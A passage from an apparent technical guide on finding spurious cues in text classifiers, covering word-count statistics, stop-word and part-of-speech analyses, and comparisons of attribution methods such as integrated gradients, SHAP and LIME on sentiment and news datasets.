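τ(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*y* − *y*\*)

where *y* is the label of the sentence with the word, *y*\* is the label of its match, and labels are 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The "refreshing" pair contributes 2 and the "spielberg" pair contributes 0.

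These estimates are rough because the label applies to the whole sentence, but the match covers at most ten words of it. A sentence that begins "it's rare to see a movie that" could easily end in praise. Many words also have no close match. Wang and Culotta found that "spielberg" and several genuine words had very similar estimated effects, and that the closeness of the matches distinguished "spielberg" from those words better than the effects did.

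They therefore trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine, using words the annotators had already marked. Its inputs include the estimated effect, the effect among the five closest matches, several measures of how close the matches are, and the word's original weight. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine word. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

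| Dataset | Sentences | Words marked spurious / genuine | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review snippets | 10,662 | 90 / 174 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 119 / 100 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Abusive Wikipedia comments | 15,216 | 40 / 73 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Abusive tweets | 6,774 | 72 / 45 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

An AUC of 0.66 means that about a third of such pairs come out in the wrong order. That is good enough to decide which words a person should check first, but not to replace the person. The scores held up fairly well when the sorting classifier was trained on a different dataset, so an analyst may not need to mark words again for each new dataset. With so few marked words, differences of a few points between the last two columns may be noise.

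For film reviews, the words the classifier ranked as most spurious included "russian", "benigni" (the actor Roberto Benigni) and "animated", and the most genuine included "refreshing" and "horrible". Many of its mistakes involved words too rare to have good matches. In the film data, the average closeness of the matches had a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect on the label (0.8). The classifier was therefore partly detecting words that fit into common phrases, as opinion words often do, and not only words that change the label.

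Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original sentence classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested it separately on sentences where the spurious words point to the wrong label, such as negative sentences with "spielberg", and on sentences where they point to the right one. AUC on the misleading sentences rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews, but AUC on the helpful sentences fell by about 20% for both. Performance on the two groups combined gradually declined because there were more helpful sentences.

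Keeping only the words in a ready-made dictionary of opinion words worked less well. The dictionary lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a book review, and it could not distinguish "tell funny jokes" from "this movie is a joke".

### What stop words reveal

Analysts often discard stop words, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", before they count anything. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, did the reverse. They deleted everything except the stop words, shuffled those to destroy their order, and trained BERT on what remained. They also built a simple score from counts alone:

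score = Σ log( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) )

The sum is over the stop words *x* in a text. *P*(*x*) is the word's share of all stop words in positive training texts, and *Q*(*x*) is its share in negative ones. A score above zero counts as a prediction of "positive". All test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Score from counts |
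|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| Twitter (positive or negative emotion) | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

Stop words were most informative in IMDB and Yelp, probably because longer reviews contain more of them and many weak associations with a label add up. A list that scores each word separately by odds ratio would rank most of these words low and miss how well they can predict the label together.

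Shuffled stop words can carry some real information about sentiment, although Liusie and colleagues argue that they should have no bearing on the label. The study used a standard list from the NLTK software library, which includes "not", "no", "but" and "very". "Not" is a genuine cue for sentiment, and a negative review may well contain more negation. Some of the accuracy above 50% could come from such words, but the experiment does not show how much.

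A second experiment tested classifiers trained on full IMDB reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 94% on IMDB to 82% on Rotten Tomatoes snippets and 71% on tweets. The accuracy of a network of the same design without pretraining fell from 88% to 74% and 59%. When given only the shuffled stop words of IMDB reviews, BERT scored 58% and the other network 60%, so both had learned some of the association between stop words and sentiment even though the training reviews contained better evidence.

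To see whether this affected predictions on other data, Liusie and colleagues ranked the tweets by the stop-word score from IMDB. The ranking was only weakly related to the tweets' true labels, but it was clearly related to the predictions of the network without pretraining and slightly related to BERT's. They conclude that stop words contributed to the loss of accuracy on new data. That is plausible for the network without pretraining, but the size of the contribution is unknown because nobody retrained the network with the stop words balanced or removed, and tweets differ from film reviews in many other ways.

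### Counting by part of speech

One can run a part-of-speech tagger over the training data and repeat the count with tagged words. "Love" as a verb and "love" as a noun become separate entries, each with its own *n*, *p* and *z*, but with fewer examples per entry.

Testing a whole category, such as adjectives, takes an extra step because almost every review contains an adjective, so the presence of one does not distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. One can instead compute the share of each text's words that are adjectives, mark the texts above the median, and apply the *z* formula to that group. If 60% of 12,500 such reviews were positive, *z* would be 22, and adjectives as a category would go on the list.

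Part-of-speech tags need checking first, especially in headlines. *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) quotes an AG News item headlined "Oil and Economy Cloud Stocks' Outlook". "Cloud" is a verb here, but a tagger could label it a proper noun because it is capitalised. Such errors would inflate the proper noun count in the topics with the most capitalised headlines.

Categories can also pool words that are too rare to test alone. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, did this without a tagger. They fitted a grammar to the unlabelled sentences, so that words and phrases used in similar positions fell into the same category. They then scored each phrase by its mutual information with the label, which is the average PMI over all combinations of phrase present or absent and label positive or negative. A phrase that occurs only once therefore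 gets a low score, even if its PMI is high.

In IMDB, one category consisted of names. A group that included Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll and Ed Wood appeared in 174 training reviews, of which 95.5% were negative. Another, with Walter Matthau and James Stewart, appeared in 751 reviews, of which 88.6% were positive. A second category contained ratings such as "3/10", and a third contained lengths of time. Few people would have suspected this third category, but negative reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention how long the film was.

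The pooled percentages for the names are high partly because Friedman and colleagues grouped names by the label each one mostly occurred with. If every name occurred in just one review, the "negative" group would be 100% negative even if names had no connection with sentiment. Forming the groups on one half of the data and computing the percentages on the other half would avoid this problem.

### Names and source tags in news

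In topic data, the count will flag many names, because people and companies make news in particular fields. Another AG News item in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* is a World story about Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, meeting Moshe Katsav, then president of Israel. Katsav left office in 2007, so his name is out of date as a cue. If the texts have dates, comparing counts across years of publication can expose such names.

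News text also contains tags that identify the agency supplying the story, such as the "(AP) AP -" and "(Reuters) Reuters -" that open some of the items reproduced in *ag news error analysis*. These tags don't describe the event, but they will predict the topic if an agency supplies more stories on some topics than on others. Suppose that 3,000 items carry one agency's tag and 40% of them are Business, compared with 25% of all items. Then *z* is 19, even though a classifier that guessed Business whenever it saw the tag would be wrong 60% of the time. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023) lists "Reuters" and "AP" among the highest-scoring tokens for AG News classifiers.

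The clearest example is the word "Reuters" in ISOT, a dataset of real and fake news whose real articles all came from Reuters. *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports that articles beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and its experiments used a version of the dataset without the source information. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (September 2026), Verma found the Reuters tag in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. But when Verma removed the tag and retrained a logistic regression classifier, the F1 score, which reflects both missed fake articles and false alarms, fell only from 0.994 to 0.989.

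The small drop shows that other words could take the tag's place, not that the original classifier ignored the tag. The real articles had "said" and weekday names, as agency reports do, while the fake ones had "video" and "getty", from the photo agency's credits. When Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights from a cleaned version, the F1 score fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. When two labels come from different publishers, the cue is a whole style of writing, and removing suspect words one at a time will not get rid of it.

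Not every news dataset has this problem. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) reports a search of 199 French articles for bylines, section headings and publishers' web domains. Only four tokens matched, and masking them changed none of the results. The search used a fixed list of patterns, so it could not have detected a difference in house style.

### From the list to the model

A classifier may not use a word even if the word correlates strongly with a label in the data. Serrano and colleagues looked for signs of use with ordinary test data. They took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and compared the model's accuracy on test texts where a word appeared with its usual label to its accuracy on texts where the word appeared with another label. If the model had not learned the association, the two accuracies should be about equal.

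For versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI and on a set of possibly duplicate questions, the texts with the usual label were easier by far more than chance could explain. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the evidence was weak and varied between three training runs, with probabilities under chance of 0.6%, 2.4% and 5.3%. A smaller network trained from scratch showed overwhelming evidence of the association, even though it used the same QNLI data and therefore the same word counts.

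This comparison suits tasks where single words should not matter. In sentiment data, a positive review that contains "dull" is harder for any reader, so a gap in accuracy would not by itself indicate a fault.

Two features can also predict the label equally well in training, and so get the same score in a table of counts, but have very unequal influence on the model. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on generated passages in which two features always occurred together. In one case, the Spanish passages were all computer code and the English ones were all prose. The fine-tuned model classified Spanish prose and English code by language, not by whether the passage was code. Assigning a single strength to each of 37 features predicted which feature in a pair the model would follow for 92% of the pairs not used to calculate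 the strengths. The strengths changed with the training method, and those from full fine-tuning were only weakly correlated with those from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

The list can miss cues from pretraining, words too rare to pass the test, and combinations of words. Serrano and colleagues reweighted their training examples to balance thousands of single words more evenly between the labels. The models trained on SNLI and the duplicate questions still did better on texts with the usual labels, and in all three reweighted datasets, two-word phrases had become less balanced.

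## Measuring reliance with attribution scores, by word and by part of speech

Unlike word counts, attribution scores measure the classifier itself, by estimating how much each token contributes to a given prediction. In logistic regression, a token's score is the word's weight. In a network such as BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it, and the main attribution methods differ in how they divide these joint effects among the words.

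An invented classifier makes the difference visible. It computes a sentiment score *s* for "Spielberg's new film is dull", where *a* is 1 if "Spielberg" is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* does the same for "dull":

*s* = *a* − 3*b* − 0.6*ab*

The other words have no effect. By itself the name adds 1 to the score, but next to "dull" it adds only 0.4.

| Words present | *s* |
|---|---|
| "Spielberg" and "dull" | −2.6 |
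| "Spielberg" only | 1.0 |
| "dull" only | −3.0 |
| Neither | 0 |

If we convert *s* to a probability as in logistic regression, −2.6 corresponds to a 7% chance that the review is positive, so the classifier correctly labels the sentence as negative.

### Erasing one word at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out erasure, removes one word and records how much the output changes. With every word included, the score is −2.6. Without "Spielberg" the score is −3.0, so the name gets −2.6 − (−3.0) = 0.4, which means it pushed the prediction towards positive. Without "dull" the score is 1.0, so "dull" gets −2.6 − 1.0 = −3.6.

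The two numbers add up to −3.2, although the sentence scores only −2.6, because each subtraction includes the whole joint effect, which is therefore counted twice. Words that repeat an opinion can get scores that are too small, because removing only one of them may change almost nothing.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure to the film sentences behind SST-2, using five labels from very negative to very positive. They measured the change in the loss, *L* = −log *P*(correct label), which is close to zero when a model is confident and right. Written so that a helpful word scores above zero, their formula is

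importance of a word = average of (*L* without the word − *L*) / *L*

In the most accurate of the three networks, "masterpiece" scored 104, "sweetest" 47 and "dreadful" 44. A negative score means the model did better without the word. The lowest score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

Negative scores are a good place to look for spurious cues, but this formula makes them look small. The loss can't fall below zero, so no word can score below −1, but helpful words' scores have no upper limit. In the invented sentence, "dull" scores 17.3 and "Spielberg" scores −0.32, a ratio of more than fifty to one in size, compared with nine to one when measured on *s*. For an audit it is better to apply erasure to *s* directly, which also removes the need for a correct label.

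### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Networks represent each token as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and standard software can compute the gradients for all of these numbers at once. But the gradient can be zero for an important input if the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Similarly, when a classifier gives a label a probability of 99.9%, small input changes may barely affect that probability, so the gradients can be close to zero even for the words that led to the label.

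Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight path from a baseline input *x*′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input *x*, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

*F* is the output of the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. Each *x*ᵢ is one number in a token's embedding, so a token's score is the sum of the scores for all its numbers. Programs approximate the integral with an average over *m* evenly spaced points.

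In the invented classifier, the baseline is *a* = *b* = 0, and at each point on the path both *a* and *b* equal α. The gradient for "Spielberg" is 1 − 0.6α, which averages 0.7. The gradient for "dull" is −3 − 0.6α, which averages −3.3. These averages are the two words' scores, and they add up to −2.6, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the sentence and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds whenever the integral is exact, so the sum can be used to check an approximation. With only four points, the scores are 0.625 and −3.375, and their sum is off by 6%. With 20 points, it is off by 1%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise developers to check the sum and add points if necessary.

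For text, they recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. This does not correspond to any real text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) mention another option, the special token that stands for an unknown word.

The baseline determines what a word is compared with. With a baseline of zeros, "Spielberg" is compared with having nothing in its place. If the baseline is instead the same sentence with another director's name, split into the same number of tokens, only the name differs. By completeness, the scores of the name's tokens then add up to the entire difference in output between the two sentences.

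Sundararajan and colleagues used attribution scores to find a likely spurious cue in a network they had trained to sort questions by the type of answer required, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. In an example about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the scores showed that the network used "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a text, one starts with no words, adds the words in some order and records how much the output changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If "Spielberg" arrives before "dull", it adds 1. If it arrives afterwards, it adds 0.4. Its value is therefore 0.7, and the same calculation gives −3.3 for "dull". For token *i* in a text of *T* tokens, the general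 formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*T* − |*C*| − 1)! / *T*! ] × [ *v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*) ]

The sum runs over every set *C* of the other tokens, |*C*| is the number of tokens in the set, and *v*(*C*) is the output when only those tokens are present.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the invented sentence because its formula is simple. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case where the two methods disagree, using a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With input values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

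Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens. Thirty tokens have more than a billion subsets, so programs use approximations, most of them under the name SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed how to estimate all the Shapley values at once by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of subsets.

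Measuring a word's attribution also requires deciding what it means for the word to be absent. Zafar and colleagues replace it with the unknown-word token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, contrast such substitutions with averaging the model's output over realistic texts that contain the remaining words. The two approaches give the same values only if words occur independently, which they never do in real language. Averaging can also give credit to a word that the model ignores, because the word makes other, influential words more likely. Substitution is a more direct way to find out what a classifier uses, but it feeds the classifier unnatural text.

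LIME, another widely used method, creates many versions of the text with random words removed and records the prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. For the invented sentence, suppose the full version has a weight of 1, each version missing one word has a weight of 0.5, and the version missing both has a weight of 0.25. The fit then gives "Spielberg" a score of 0.6 and "dull" a score of −3.4. Lundberg and Lee's regression is a form of LIME with weights chosen so that the scores are Shapley values.

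| Method | "Spielberg" | "dull" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out erasure | 0.4 | −3.6 | −3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.6 | −3.4 | −2.8 |

All four methods give the same direction for each word's effect, but their estimates of the name's effect differ in size by almost a factor of two. In a real network, where many words interact, the differences can be much larger.

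### One word across many texts

An attribution score from one text is weak evidence of how a classifier uses a word in general. To measure a classifier's reliance on "Spielberg", one can compute the name's score for the positive label in every review that contains it and average the scores. A positive score in nearly all of these reviews, including the negative ones, suggests that the classifier uses the name as evidence for the positive label.

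Averages and totals can rank words very differently. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a Swedish BERT to tell which of two parties a speaker in parliament belonged to. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 58% and 56% for two human annotators. For each correctly classified speech, they kept the ten words with the highest LIME scores, then divided each word's total score by the number of times the word occurred. For the Moderate party, the Swedish words for "left-wing government" and "poverty alleviation" ranked near the top, and those for "as" and "one" at the bottom.

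That order is largely a result of the division. A stop word with a tiny effect in a thousand speeches can have a larger total than a political term with a strong effect in five. The classifier may still use stop words despite their low ranking. Saynova and colleagues found that common words such as "also" helped a simpler classifier, trained on the same speeches, to predict the party. An average is better for finding words that have a strong effect when they occur, and a total is better for judging how much of the classifier's overall behaviour involves a word.

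### From tokens to parts of speech

To get a profile by part of speech, one adds up the scores of all the adjectives, all the proper nouns and so on:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the score for the positive label, and use it for every text.
2. Join word pieces. If the tokenizer splits "Spielberg" into two pieces that score 0.5 and 0.2, the name gets 0.7.
3. Run the tagger on the original sentence, with its capitals and punctuation, and match each tag to a joined word.
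4. Normalise by dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the text, so that every text counts equally.
5. Add up the scores for each part of speech and average the results over the texts.

Adding the scores of a word's pieces makes sense for integrated gradients and Shapley values because, as Zafar and colleagues point out, these scores sum to the output. A tagger and a tokenizer sometimes split the text at different places. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, handle this by comparing character positions. If a word covers characters 2 to 5 and a token covers characters 4 to 6, the word gets two thirds of the token's score. BERT also adds marker tokens at the start and end of each text, which can receive scores and are best given their own category.

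The sums can use signed or absolute scores. In "superb but dull", the two adjectives might score 3 and −3. With signed scores, adjectives would get a total of zero and appear irrelevant. Absolute scores avoid this but hide the direction, so reporting both is useful for sentiment.

### When the choice of summary changes the answer

Consider a text of 20 tokens in which 8 nouns hold 40% of the absolute attribution and 2 adjectives hold 25%. Whether the classifier relies more on nouns or on adjectives depends on the summary:

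| | Nouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tokens | 8 of 20, or 40% | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Total share of the attribution | 40% | 25% |
| Average share per token | 0.40 / 8 = 0.05 | 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 |
| Attribution relative to frequency | 40% / 40% = 1.0 | 25% / 10% = 2.5 |

Nouns have the highest total, and adjectives rank first on the other two measures. Those two measures always give the same ranking within a single text, because the ratio is the average share per token divided by the average for all tokens (0.05 here). Their rankings can differ over a collection of texts of different lengths.

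If the scores were random, every category would on average have a ratio of 1.0, and nouns would hold 40% of the total because they make up 40% of the tokens. The nouns' larger share of the total is therefore no evidence that the classifier favours nouns. It may still matter in practice, because removing all the nouns could change the prediction more than removing the two adjectives.

Some studies count the parts of speech among the highest-scoring tokens, which also favours common categories. Suppose the top 30% of this text, six tokens, consists of its two adjectives, three of its nouns and a verb. Nouns make up half of this list, even though it includes both adjectives and leaves out most of the nouns.

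### Profiles of sentiment classifiers

Dong, Guan and colleagues used this kind of count in *Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on 20,000 texts each from SST-2 and AG News, then computed SHAP scores for 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Nouns, adjectives and verbs dominated the top 30% of tokens for all three models on both datasets. Adverbs took a clearly larger share on SST-2 than on AG News.

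These results fit the idea that sentiment classifiers use words such as "painfully" and "surprisingly". But Dong and colleagues did not adjust for how common each part of speech was. Film reviews may simply contain more adverbs than news does, and nouns would rank high in news even if the scores were random. They also seem to have tagged the models' word pieces without joining them into words, so a rare word split into three pieces would count three times.

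*Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) found that nouns made up 47% to 66% of the most important words in seven instructional prompts, depending on the large language model. Here too, we need the share of nouns among all the words in the prompts to tell whether the models favoured nouns.

Lai and colleagues compared the important words with all the words in the test set, using Yelp, SST-2, and a set of real and fake hotel reviews. Adjectives were more prominent among the important words for the two sentiment tasks than for detecting fake reviews. Determiners such as "the" were under-represented in every case.

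They mainly studied how the important words vary between types of model, training a linear classifier, a set of decision trees, a recurrent network and BERT on the same data. The linear classifier and the decision trees shared more important words with each other than with the recurrent network or BERT. For one Yelp review, the linear classifier's top ten included "sauce", "seating" and "park", while BERT's included "ingredients", "dinner" and a full stop. The recurrent network also strongly emphasized nouns when detecting fake reviews, while the linear classifier and the decision trees did not.

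Part of this variation may come from the measurements. Each type of model had its own built-in measure of importance, such as the weights of the linear classifier or, for the recurrent network and BERT, attention (the weights a network uses to combine information from different tokens). When Lai and colleagues applied LIME to all the models instead, the important words became more alike across models. LIME and SHAP also generally moved the part-of-speech profiles closer to the profile of the whole test set, with some exceptions for the recurrent network and BERT. The models may have been more similar than they appeared under their built-in measures. But noise in the LIME and SHAP scores would have the same effect on the profiles, because random scores reproduce the profile of the text.

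Even two copies of the same network with equal accuracy can have different part-of-speech profiles. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) fine-tuned one BERT normally and another with a penalty that kept its attention close to the output of TextRank, a program that extracts keywords. Both had an F1 score of 0.91 on SST-2's film sentences. They then multiplied each token's attention by its gradient and averaged the results by part of speech. The ordinary BERT had its highest averages for interjections, proper nouns, coordinating conjunctions such as "but", and common nouns. The BERT trained with the penalty had its highest averages for auxiliary verbs, pronouns, proper nouns, and interjections.

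If BERT used the names of directors and actors to judge sentiment, proper nouns would have a high average score, as they do here. This is only weak evidence, because some parts of speech may score high in any task. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports attribution scores for three large language models that processed stories without classifying sentiment. Interjections also ranked first there, prepositions ranked last, and proper nouns were spread across the middle with other nouns and adjectives. Comparing the part-of-speech scores of a sentiment classifier and a topic classifier on the same reviews would show which categories stand out because of the task.

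### Names in news classifiers

Chrysostomou and Aletras also produced an AG News profile for the BERT that they had trained to attend to keywords, and this model seems to rely heavily on names. The profile has a very high peak for proper nouns, which they explain by noting that names such as "NATO" can indicate the topic. The peak stands out against the profile of the ordinary BERT, so it is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces the same reliance. Symbols that the tagger could not identify also had a high average, which Chrysostomou and Aletras consider a limitation.

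The news agency tags discussed earlier also appear in attribution results. For each AG News topic, *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* adds up each token's scores over the items that a RoBERTa model assigned to that topic, then gives extra weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia. With Shapley-value scores, "Reuters" was among the top 50 tokens for all four topics. With a form of erasure that hides three tokens at a time, "AFP", a French agency, was in the top 50 for World, Sports and Sci/Tech. The lists also shared weekday names and fragments of place names, such as "ONDON" from "LONDON".

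A word that ranks high for every topic can't identify the topic by itself. The classifier might be using "Reuters" in combination with other words, but a simpler explanation is that the ranking favors frequent words. Agency names occur in many news items and are much rarer in Wikipedia, so even a tiny score per item could put them in the top 50. Computing the average score per occurrence for each topic would help to tell these explanations apart.

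Better evidence about names comes from Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*. They used 3,642 articles from the newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* in which experts had already checked the part-of-speech tags, so tagging errors were not a serious concern. After splitting the articles into 6,674 passages, they fine-tuned a German BERT to sort them into eight topics, with an average F1 score of 0.72. They computed SHAP scores and kept the top 10% of the tokens that contributed to the correct topic. For each part of speech, they then compared

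*k* / *n* with *K* / *N*

where *k* of the *n* high-scoring tokens belong to the category, as do *K* of the *N* tokens in all the texts on that topic. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives a measure of over-representation much like the 2.5 for adjectives in the worked example.

Proper nouns were significantly over-represented for every topic except the environment. Numbers were over-represented for politics, conflicts abroad, the economy and crime. Adjectives and verbs showed no significant effect. The environment was the smallest topic, with 4% of the texts, and no part of speech reached significance for it, so the exception for proper nouns may only reflect a lack of data.

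Beyer and Frassinelli corrected for frequency, so the number of names in newspapers can't explain their result. However, their statistical test treats the high-scoring tokens as independent, even though the same name often recurs within an article and high-scoring tokens tended to be grammatically linked, as a verb is to its subject. In 5,360 cases a high-scoring token depended grammatically on another, compared with about 1,392 expected by chance. The test therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

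Second, they analysed only correctly classified passages and only tokens that supported the correct topic. This excludes every case where a name misled the classifier, as "Microsoft" might in "Microsoft sponsors Seattle marathon". To look for spurious cues, one would repeat the analysis on the errors, using the scores for the wrong topic the classifier chose.

### From a profile to a spurious cue

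A part-of-speech profile shows how attribution scores are distributed across parts of speech, but not whether the classifier used the words for their meaning. "NATO" could score high because the network associates it with governments and wars, or because the string often appeared in World items during training. The scores can be identical in both cases. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating the scores as causal effects, since most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference.

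A total for a whole category can also combine genuine and spurious cues. In the 20-token example, the adjectives' 25% could consist of 22% for "dull" and 3% for "animated", or the other way round. The first split would be reasonable for a film review and the second would be worrying, yet both give the same profile. If annotators have already marked words as spurious or genuine, as Wang and Culotta's did, one can measure the difference directly:

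spurious share = absolute scores of words marked spurious / absolute scores of all words

For these adjectives alone, the spurious share is 3/25, or 12%, in the first case and 22/25, or 88%, in the second. The measure depends on the annotators' list, so it will miss any cue that nobody suspected. Reading the highest-scoring words in each category, especially in misclassified texts, can help find missed cues.

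## Checking that the attribution method is not producing the pattern

Two attribution methods can give contradictory results for the same classifier and text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a BERT sentiment classifier and an SST-2 sentence containing the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and two other methods, including LIME, gave it the lowest. An analyst who suspected the classifier of relying on names could have confirmed or dismissed the suspicion depending on the method they chose. The choice of method can also change a whole part-of-speech profile.

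### Six methods on one model

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, applied six attribution methods to one DistilBERT model for natural language inference, the same task as in MNLI. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients, each of these multiplied by the input, LIME, and a version of SHAP. Annotators had highlighted an average of four words per item as important for the label, so Kamp and colleagues counted the parts of speech of the four highest-scoring tokens in each of 9,842 test items.

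Punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and the two multiplied versions, but not for the other three methods. Kamp and colleagues compared each method in the first group with each method in the second and with the human highlights, separately for stop words, punctuation and the five parts of speech that people highlighted most. Of these 36 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference. There were no significant differences within either group. All the methods were applied to the same model and texts, so the differences between them can't come from the model.

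Kamp and colleagues suspect that the first group of methods favours punctuation, because almost every item consists of two sentences ending in full stops, which can't reveal the label. These methods may instead be noisy. The items average 24 tokens, so two full stops are about 8% of the text, and random scores would also put about 8% punctuation in the top four. Integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with the other methods hardly more than with randomly shuffled scores, which is also consistent with noise.

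The methods agreed more when Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead of tokens, counting a phrase such as "the ships" as selected if any of its tokens was. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases, on a scale from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1 (identical selections). Chance could explain the whole improvement. The selections varied in size and averaged more than four tokens, and when the scores are shuffled, agreement between selections of this kind rises from 0.56–0.60 to 0.64–0.69. It rises less for random selections of four tokens, from 0.54 to 0.57, but those don't match the sizes of the selections in the study.

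Agreement between attribution methods on which phrase matters is also little help with a part-of-speech profile, because the profile depends on which word each method selects within the phrase. Among 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, Kamp and colleagues found that the plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951, and that gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of those. A profile based on the plain gradient would therefore suggest that the model relies on nouns, while one based on gradient times input would assign much of the importance to determiners such as "the".

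The study covers natural language inference, which depends on how two sentences relate, and not sentiment or topic classification. The differences could be larger or smaller on film reviews or news, so an analyst has to repeat the comparison on the classifier being checked.

### Models with nothing to find

Applying an attribution method to a model that has learned nothing about the task can expose patterns that the method itself produces. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated 20-token texts by drawing "table", "the" and the full stop at random, and gave the texts random labels. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, with ten random seeds each. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the classification head.

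No token could predict the label, so each of the three tokens should have ranked highest about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from equal shares on a scale from 0 to 1. The departure was 0.03 on BERT and 0.14 on ModernBERT for integrated gradients, and 0.04 and 0.30 for the plain gradient. A method that looks unbiased on one model may therefore favour certain words on another.

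In most of the tests, the plain gradient's scores also depended more on position in the text than the other methods' scores did. On ModernBERT, for example, it gave much higher scores to the start of texts made of full stops and commas. News headlines often begin with a name, so this bias could make a headline classifier seem to rely on proper nouns.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar check on real data, including SST-2 and IMDB. The researchers compared a trained classifier with a second one trained from another seed, and with an untrained one that had the same pretrained network but a random classification head. For each text, they took the 25% of tokens with the highest attribution under each classifier, then divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in at least one of the two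 sets. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. The table gives averages over four datasets and four models.

| Method | Overlap with a second trained classifier | Overlap with an untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the gradient methods, most of the pattern was already there before the classifier had learned the task. SHAP did much better on average, but not always. For RoBERTa on IMDB, its overlap was 50% with the second trained classifier and 85% with the untrained one.

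The gradient scores may still be correct. The untrained classifier contains a pretrained network, which may respond strongly to certain words, and a faithful method should show that. But an analyst who wants to know what the classifier learned from film reviews has to subtract the response that existed before training. Variation between seeds can also reflect real differences between classifiers, because reviews often express an opinion several times and two equally accurate classifiers may use different words.

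### Planting a cue

These checks can reveal a problem, but they can't show which method is right, because nobody knows which words the model really uses. Bastings and colleagues solve this by planting a cue:

1. Choose a kind of cue, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the cue at random positions, and set each label to match the cue. Bastings and colleagues added 20% more texts in this way, using new tokens that did not occur in the original data.
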